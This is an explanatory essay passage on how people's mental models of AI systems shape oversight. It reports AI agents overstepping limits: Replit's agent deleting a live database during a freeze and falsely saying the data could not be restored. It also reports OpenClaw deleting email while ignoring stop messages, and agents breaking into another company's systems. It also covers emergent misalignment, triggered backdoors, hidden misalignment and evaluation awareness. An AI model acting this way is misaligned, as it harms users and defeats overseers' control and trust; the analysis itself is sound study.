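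According to the *Peer Review File*, a referee for *Nature* argued that it was no surprise if narrow training removed refusal in general, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. The researchers answered that their model had not stopped refusing. The referee's theory could explain why a model became less safe after narrow training, but it predicted a jailbroken model, which behaves differently on the cases the team had used as a comparison.

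A second example from the interview involves "helpful-only" models, which AI companies train to answer every request so that they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Evans reports that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to be partly misaligned, which the company had neither intended nor realized. This shows that people with full access to a model can overlook such a problem, but we don't know what they would have predicted, because there is no recorded forecast.

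### How often does the model misbehave?

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 other questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. If each question had counted equally, the combined rate for all 56 would have been

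(8 × 20% + 48 × 6%) ÷ 56 = 8%.

A commenter on the forum version of Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) noted that the jailbroken model scored 5.2% on the 48 questions, almost the same as the insecure-code model's 5.7%. Those results therefore give little evidence that the effect in GPT-4o is distinct from jailbreaking. The *Nature* referee wrote that the rate for every other model tested was around 3% or less.

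In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers reply that the exact rate varies with the model and the question, and matters less than whether the effect exists. They also cite higher rates for the newer GPT-4.1 and worse scores on two existing benchmarks. This defends the discovery well, because a model that encourages a user to commit suicide has a serious fault even if it rarely does so. It doesn't help a company that wants to know how its own fine-tuned model will treat customers, because the company mostly needs the rate on its customers' questions.

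The scoring method can also label answers misaligned when nothing in them suggests malice. The researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted ratings below 30 as misaligned. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* applied this method to small models fine-tuned on ordinary data. One, trained to write fiction, answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story. Another, trained on customer service, gave dangerous advice about an electrical outlet because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Both answers scored below 30. In a comment on the post, Betley agreed that this problem matters when researchers compare how strongly models show the effect, but thought it mattered less for showing that the effect exists.

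Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it less general than the first examples suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. They then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both very large, became misaligned both times. Turner and colleagues instead used bad medical, financial and sports advice, which misaligned all nine models they tried, including one with only half a billion parameters.

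The choice of data may explain much of this difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples in the original model's activations. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. That average uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, which inflates it, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models trained on bad advice may therefore give harmful answers to the usual test questions partly because many of those questions also ask for advice.

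Experts can also generalize too far from experiments on one model. Betley and colleagues, for example, followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through its training and concluded that simply stopping early would not prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on other models. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping before it became statistically significant would have kept at least 90% of the model's new skill at writing insecure code. A model stopped at that point may still be slightly misaligned.

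### Developers who thought AI saved them time

Programmers who use AI tools every day can also be wrong about what the tools do for them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

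The developers forecast the effect before they started and estimated it again at the end. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also made forecasts.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

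The developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 119 minutes. Their forecast was closer than the outside experts', perhaps because they knew their own projects, but both groups wrongly expected AI to speed up the work. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

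After weeks of work, the developers' second estimate hardly differed from their first, probably because nobody did the same task twice. A developer who finished a task in two hours with AI had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. If AI made the work feel easier, developers could have mistaken that for saving time. The researchers found the slowdown only by comparing many tasks assigned at random.

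The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on large, familiar projects, and its result soon became a poor guide to newer tools. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those would tend to be the tasks where it helped most. METR considered the data so unreliable for this reason that it decided to redesign the experiment.

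Someone who concluded from the first trial that AI slows experts down would have been right about one set of tools, but the conclusion quickly went out of date. The later speedup doesn't make the original forecasts correct, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

### Does a model that passes a test have the trait?

Developers often test a model for a trait such as honesty and expect it to show the same trait in use. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

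1. The model behaved well on the test.
2. Whatever made it behave well on the test also controls its behavior elsewhere.
3. Therefore, it will behave well elsewhere.

The first premise can fail if the scoring is poor, as it was for the model that wrote fiction. The second premise is the bigger problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested it on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A developer who saw only the test score would have thought the model had become better behaved in general.

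Other training did carry over. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the same test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. So a good test score can reflect a broader change, but the score doesn't show whether it does. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

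Bad behavior learned from narrow training can spread widely while good behavior often doesn't, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Even the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the eight selected questions, and it misbehaved more often when the researchers asked for answers as code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) suggests that the effect spreads because every training example fits a malicious assistant and none rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere. This might explain why bad behavior spreads, but developers can't use it to predict how far a particular kind of good behavior will.

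A model can also pass because the test never presents the conditions under which it misbehaves. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain trigger. The model then showed broad misalignment only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary test without the trigger would not have revealed it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which some remedies for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

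Recent models also often recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

### Forecasts that proved right

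Experts have also made successful predictions, including some about emergent misalignment. One early theory was that training on insecure code reversed the good behavior a model had learned in fine-tuning. If so, the effect should not appear in a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Fraser proposed testing this. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that Claude 3.7, when asked for a prediction, gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model too.

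Betley and colleagues later found that it did. The base model answered every ordinary question with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. The *Nature* referee objected that this was too similar to the training data. But some of the answers, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves, had nothing to do with security flaws. Claude's forecast was therefore right, but one correct forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since forecasts made with 85% confidence should still be wrong about one time in seven.

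The same blog post quotes a commentator called Janus, who expected the effect to increase with the strength of the model. GPT-4.1, which came out after this prediction, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. The prediction held for GPT-4.1, although the trend has exceptions and Janus could have drawn on the first paper's comparison of several models.

A commenter on the work of Turner and colleagues argued that misalignment spreads in proportion to how closely a model connects the training examples with the new question, and therefore passes more easily from medical advice to relationship advice than from code to either. Li and colleagues' measurements of distance later supported this. Unlike Fraser in the earlier prediction, the commenter specified where the effect should be strong and where it should be weak, so the claim could have turned out to be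 wrong.

The most precise forecasts concern scaling, the way models improve as developers train them with more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It fitted a curve to much smaller models trained in the same way:

loss = a × C^b + c.

C is the amount of computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became. Because b is negative, the loss falls as C grows. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

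Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI also recorded predictions of how well it would do on a set of programming problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

These forecasts succeeded under favorable conditions. The training method and the measure stayed the same and only the scale changed, so the researchers could extend a trend they had already observed. The researchers in the emergent misalignment survey had no such trend, because they had to judge whether training on one kind of task would affect answers to quite different questions. Even a measured trend can reverse, as it did on hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did better.

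## How folk theories guide oversight decisions

Overseers act on what they believe about a system. Suppose a company uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts to pay. The finance manager who oversees it thinks the model struggles with whatever people find hard to read, so she approves it for printed invoices but not handwritten ones, has a clerk check the blurred scans, stops the system when a bad batch of scans comes in, and tests each new version on messy handwriting. If the model actually goes wrong on invoices in foreign currencies, she has based all of these decisions on the wrong kind of error.

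A badly chosen test can keep an overseer from finding out that a folk theory is wrong, as happened when OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o. Folk theories can also become rules for a whole profession, as they have in publishers' AI policies.

### When is a check worth its cost?

An overseer who wants to keep costs down should check a case when the believed chance of failure times the loss is greater than the cost of checking:

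check if (1 − r) × L > c.

Here r is the reliability the overseer believes the system has, L is the loss from an uncaught failure, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose the clerk's time costs $5 per invoice and a wrong payment costs the company $200. Checking then pays if the believed chance of failure is above 5 ÷ 200 = 2.5%, which means the believed reliability is below 97.5%.

The manager decides based on how reliable they believe the system is, but its true reliability determines what the company loses. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its model of radiologists' decisions. The table shows the average cost per invoice when belief and truth differ.

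| Believed reliability | True reliability | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | Don't check | $2 | $2 |
| 99% | 90% | Don't check | $20 | $5 |
| 90% | 99% | Check | $5 | $2 |

A manager who still believes the model is 99% reliable after its reliability has fallen to 90% will leave invoices unchecked and lose an average of $20 on each, $15 more than if the clerk checked them all. Checking every invoice when the model is 99% reliable wastes only $3 on each. A mistaken belief costs nothing if it leads to the right decision. For example, a manager who thinks the model is 60% reliable when it is 90% reliable will have every invoice checked, which is the right choice at either level.

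The rule holds only if a check always catches the failure. If the clerk catches only a share d of the wrong amounts, the rule becomes (1 − r) × d × L > c. A clerk who catches half of them is worth paying only if reliability is below 95%. The rule also leaves out the information that checks provide about reliability. A manager who never checks because the model seems 99% reliable may not learn that its reliability has fallen until suppliers complain, so it can be worth checking a few invoices even when the inequality does not hold.

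In medicine or child protection, people may disagree about the size of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues handle this by repeating their calculations with a wide range of values for the loss from a missed diagnosis.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the assessments with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

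The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate, because they improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

The researchers explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. The model that fitted their behavior best was roughly

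final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × own log-odds,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the difference between the log-odds from its estimate and those from the condition's usual frequency. Correct weights would both be 1, and the first term would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information.

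Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI then gives 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will count it in favor of the condition, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to about 50%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, the radiologist has counted the shadow twice, and the AI's lower figure might have been a reason to revise the estimate downward.

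Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from "an incorrect mental model of AI predictions". If their model was wrong, lack of information was not the reason. Before starting, they had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and learned that it used only the X-ray, and about 60% had worked with AI tools before.

The researchers calculate that, because of these mistakes, a hospital would usually do best to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. For one common finding, if a missed diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those cases they should work without the AI. The AI in this study was an image classifier that gives probabilities, and the researchers caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

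### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

Other professionals have caught a system's errors. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The workers decided which calls to send for investigation, but the tool marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

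The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had displayed scores that were too high or too low. Most were only slightly off, but the fault let researchers study how workers responded to wrong scores in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyzed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated what the scores should have been.

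When the tool marked a case as mandatory to investigate, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment. Among the investigated families in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the rest.

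The workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They could judge a family's risk without knowing about the fault, even if their theory of how the tool worked was quite wrong, because they had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records. Those records were correct in the county's data system even when the tool had used a zero.

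The researchers suggest that workers also benefited from having time to read the records and from having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. Workers hired after the tool was introduced might depend on the score more. The study also measures errors against the tool's own corrected score, which can be wrong about a family too. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

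Having information that an AI lacks may not be enough by itself for people to gain more from the AI. Radiologists who had a patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, gained no more from the AI than radiologists who didn't have the history.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, so users made a small oversight decision each time.

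In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people used these controls. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

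This could mean that experienced users had learned when the agent needs help. But users also interrupt when they change their minds, even if the agent has made no error. People who reach 750 sessions have probably also had better results than those who gave up. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, copy published by The Greek Courier) that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. Interrupting also works only if the damage is slow or reversible. Someone who sees the agent delete a database can stop its next command but can't undo the deletion by interrupting.

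Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but plans are easier to judge because users know what they want done. Rejecting a plan may also only mean that the user preferred another approach.

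A better test of attention is whether people stop a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run such a command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the request did no harm. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

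This decline may have happened because each harmless prompt made testers more confident that the next would be harmless. Boredom could have the same effect, and nobody asked the testers what they believed. They were also working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files.

If checking catches as few as 13.6% of failures, failures have to be about seven times as common before checking is worth its cost. With the finance manager's costs, that would require a system less than about 82% reliable. In such conditions, it is not unreasonable for users to stop reading the prompts, but they are mistaken if they keep clicking "approve" and feel protected.

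Anthropic also tested a classifier that reviews each command and blocks the risky ones. It stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the agent gets more done when it doesn't wait for approval.

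In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users of the new default therefore need a theory of what the classifier will miss as well as what the agent will do.

### Does human oversight make a system safe?

Governments often answer worries about an AI system by requiring a person to review its output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on AI in government. The reasoning behind it has four premises and a conclusion:

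1. The overseer understands what the system can and can't do.
2. The overseer notices when it fails.
3. The overseer has the time and authority to step in.
4. The overseer then acts, and acts correctly.
5. Therefore, human oversight makes the system safe.

To prevent a failure, an overseer must understand the system, notice the failure, be able to step in, and act correctly. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. Oversight would then prevent 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of failures. A system that fails in 10% of cases would still do harm in about 3.4% of all cases, which is a great improvement but may not be safe.

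*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on abilities that people mostly lack. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer to a business case show that even skilled professionals find it difficult to understand a system. But the Allegheny workers show that understanding the system isn't always necessary. An overseer who can judge each case independently may catch errors without knowing what causes them, but a committee that approves a system in advance can't do this.

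The difference between the Allegheny workers and the coding testers suggests that whether overseers notice failures depends heavily on their working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Formal authority is easier to provide than time, and the Allegheny workers used theirs even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

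Overseers who do intervene can also make matters worse. A radiologist who is less accurate than the AI will sometimes overrule it when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration.

Green also objects that officials who believe the argument may adopt a faulty algorithm because they expect a person to catch its errors. When the algorithm does harm, the blame can fall on that person instead of on the agency or the company that built it. The belief that "a human will catch it" is also a folk theory, about how a person and a machine will perform together. If a system is right 90% of the time and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the failures, the combination is right only 91.4% of the time, and an official who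 expected 99% would approve it by mistake.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence doesn't justify removing people. Green accepts the Allegheny result, and De-Arteaga and colleagues take it as a warning against full automation, because any statistical model will make errors and software can always fail. Oversight can also be worth having without making a system safe, if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. These replies refute the claim that human oversight never works, but they don't support the original argument, because a policy that only requires a reviewer doesn't provide the time, records and experience that the Allegheny workers had.

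Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The people who judge the evidence will have folk theories too, but they can demand an experiment like the one with the coding testers, which a worker with a queue of cases can't do.

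### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of the argument's premises into legal requirements. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and others that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

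- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people by their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't mention time, although "support" in Article 26 could be read to include it.

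An overseer can recognize unexpected performance only by having expectations, so meeting a requirement to monitor a system depends on the overseer's theory of how it behaves. A list of known limitations would help, but it might not have helped in Allegheny, where nobody knew about the fault at first and access to the original records helped more.

The requirement about automation bias covers only the mistake of relying on AI too much. On average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and a warning against over-reliance could have made that worse. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, in a system's design and the setting where people use it. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. It is also unclear how an inspector would establish that oversight is effective, which *How to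 Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. It also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

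Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. But a company with an exempt hiring system may start to receive applications from another country, and the people overseeing the system may then need a new theory of how it behaves, even though its design hasn't changed.

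## What events reveal that a theory is wrong

People often find out that they need a new theory only when a system does something they did not expect. Researchers who study aircraft cockpits call such an event an automation surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) takes the term from a 1997 chapter that Woods and Sarter wrote with Billings. It covers situations in which a crew is "surprised by actions taken (or not taken)" by the system that flies the aircraft, as when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. More generally, an automation surprise is an event in which an automated system behaves in a way its operator did not expect and cannot at first explain.

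A crew's theory of the automation is already wrong some time before the aircraft surprises them. A pilot may enter a command in the wrong mode, or the automation may change mode by itself in response to its sensors. From then on, the crew is mistaken about what the aircraft will do. The cockpit displays contain information about the mismatch, but Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice it only when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

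According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They were describing 1990s airliners, but an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps after one request can easily meet all three conditions.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

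A theory can also be wrong about the people who have to deal with a surprise. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail stabilizer to bring the nose down. In the original version, a high reading from one of two sensors could trigger it. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

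Boeing's safety assessment relied on assumptions about what pilots would do if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) lists four of them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately, and follow the procedure they had memorized. The company used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with government guidance.

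The company had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. But the tests did not include the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not get the other warnings those faults would produce.

On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The false reading triggered MCAS, made the captain's control column shake, and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew kept countering it but did not fully reverse the last few movements, and all 189 people aboard died. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault, killing 157. Its crew discussed the switches that cut off the automatic movement and apparently used them, but the aircraft remained hard to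 hold level. The flight data suggest that the automatic movement had been switched back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted once more.

Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* reports that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The previous Lion Air flight offers some support for this, because a different crew met the same fault, switched off the automatic movement and landed safely. But the NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew that landed safely had countered the movement several times before switching it off.

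Indonesian investigators called it "inappropriate" to rely on pilots' trained procedures, according to AirInsight, because training for the new aircraft had not covered this procedure again and nothing in the cockpit directly linked the nose-down movement to the procedure. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they also found errors by the regulator and by the airline's pilots and mechanics. Boeing's theory may have been reasonable for the event it simulated, in which a stabilizer moves by itself while everything else looks normal. The theory did not match what happened when the same fault set off several alarms at once.

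### A database that Replit's agent could delete

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. The app's test and live versions shared a single database, so the agent could alter live data while it was working on the app. SaaStr admits in its account that the team had never imagined the two versions would share a database. The team also expected the agent to obey a freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything.

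The team had wanted the agent to make changes for days, but the freeze now required it to make none. The team repeated this instruction eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

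Replit responded by separating the two kinds of database, improving its recovery tools and announcing a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that data was gone. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he also advised users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch. That advice addresses the more serious mistake, because a user who knows that an agent can reach live data has reason to worry however well it has followed instructions so far.

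### An email agent that lost an instruction

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This worked for weeks in a small test inbox, and she expected the agent to keep asking for permission when she gave it her real one.

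The real inbox was much bigger. By Yue's account, it filled the model's context and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails in bulk in February 2026. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini to shut the agent down, and learned that sending an agent a message to stop does not reliably stop it.

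Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) says it was the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it was hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. All three rely on what Yue posted. One command in her screenshots excluded recent emails and those on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

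Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that success in the test inbox had made her overconfident. The test used the same agent and the same instruction, but it could not reveal a fault that appears only when the context fills up. Short trials can also mislead because errors accumulate over longer tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, gives the example of a system that is 95% accurate on each step and must complete 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the system will complete all 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

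AI companies have been surprised too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, disproving the belief that the agents were isolated.

### Do failures correct theories?

Somebody learned something from each of these events, and one might conclude that wrong theories don't last because failures correct them. For a failure to do so, several things have to happen:

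1. Someone notices the failure.
2. They blame it on the right cause.
3. The failure fits the true theory better than its rivals.
4. The people who need the lesson receive it and keep it.

People often learn from failures in this way, though each step can go wrong. Woods and Sarter found that pilots' expertise usually makes up for badly designed automation, partly because pilots warn one another about its traps.

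### Silent failures

A silent failure is a case in which a theory is wrong and nobody notices, so there is no surprise. The number of surprises is

surprises = disagreement cases × share that the person notices.

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 emails and handles 50 of them in ways its user would not have predicted. If the user notices one in ten of these, they will see five surprises and may think they can predict the agent 99.5% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. If an agent deletes a few old newsletters each week, its user might never notice.

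People can also miss a failure because they trust the system more than themselves. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes a program called KnowMe that infers people's personalities from their social media posts. Users readily accepted its assessment over their own view of themselves. The paper also cites a study in which people judged completely random output to be moderately accurate. Someone who changes their mind whenever the system's output contradicts their view can't notice its errors. The people who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o were in a similar position.

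Skilled operators can hide failures from a system's designers by recovering from them. In Woods and Sarter's research, most breakdowns between crews and automation had no significant consequences, because something or someone redirected events in time. A designer who hears only about accidents misses the failures that crews notice and correct, and so keeps believing that pilots understand the automation when they are actually coping well without understanding it.

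### Blaming the wrong cause

Woods and Sarter collected designers' reactions to evidence of such breakdowns. Some designers replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew's behavior had been erratic. The first claim can be true, as it was for MCAS, which did what its design specified when a sensor gave a high reading. But a designer who stops there will look for better pilots instead of revising the theory of how pilots behave. Woods and Sarter also reject the conclusion that there is simply too much automation. They want investigators to study how the crew and the automation worked together.

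After the Replit deletion, Lemkin concluded that all AI systems "lie". SaaStr's account also includes a simpler explanation for the agent's false claim about recovery. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it could have been wrong without trying to deceive anyone. Both explanations support checking what an agent writes, but only the second suggests giving the agent better information, which Replit then did.

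People can also blame the same kind of failure on different causes. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 users of ChatGPT 3.5. Experienced users treated ChatGPT's nonsensical answers as errors, while novices took them for autonomous acts. Participants' views of it also changed abruptly. They had found it polite and soothing, but then saw it as either an alien or a human-like being that might be hostile to people.

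These novices revised their theories greatly but in the wrong direction, since a meaningless answer is hardly evidence of hostility. The experienced users were closer to the truth. But calling a failure "just an error" can let people keep a theory unchanged, because that explanation doesn't predict when the next error will come. The study was small and used an old model, so while it suggests that people can interpret the same failure in opposite ways, it is weaker evidence of how many do.

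### When rival theories fit the same failure

A failure can refute the theory that a system always works without showing which of the alternatives is true. For two theories A and B, the rules of probability give

odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × (chance of the failure if A is true ÷ chance if B is true).

If both theories made the failure equally likely, the odds stay the same, however dramatic the failure was.

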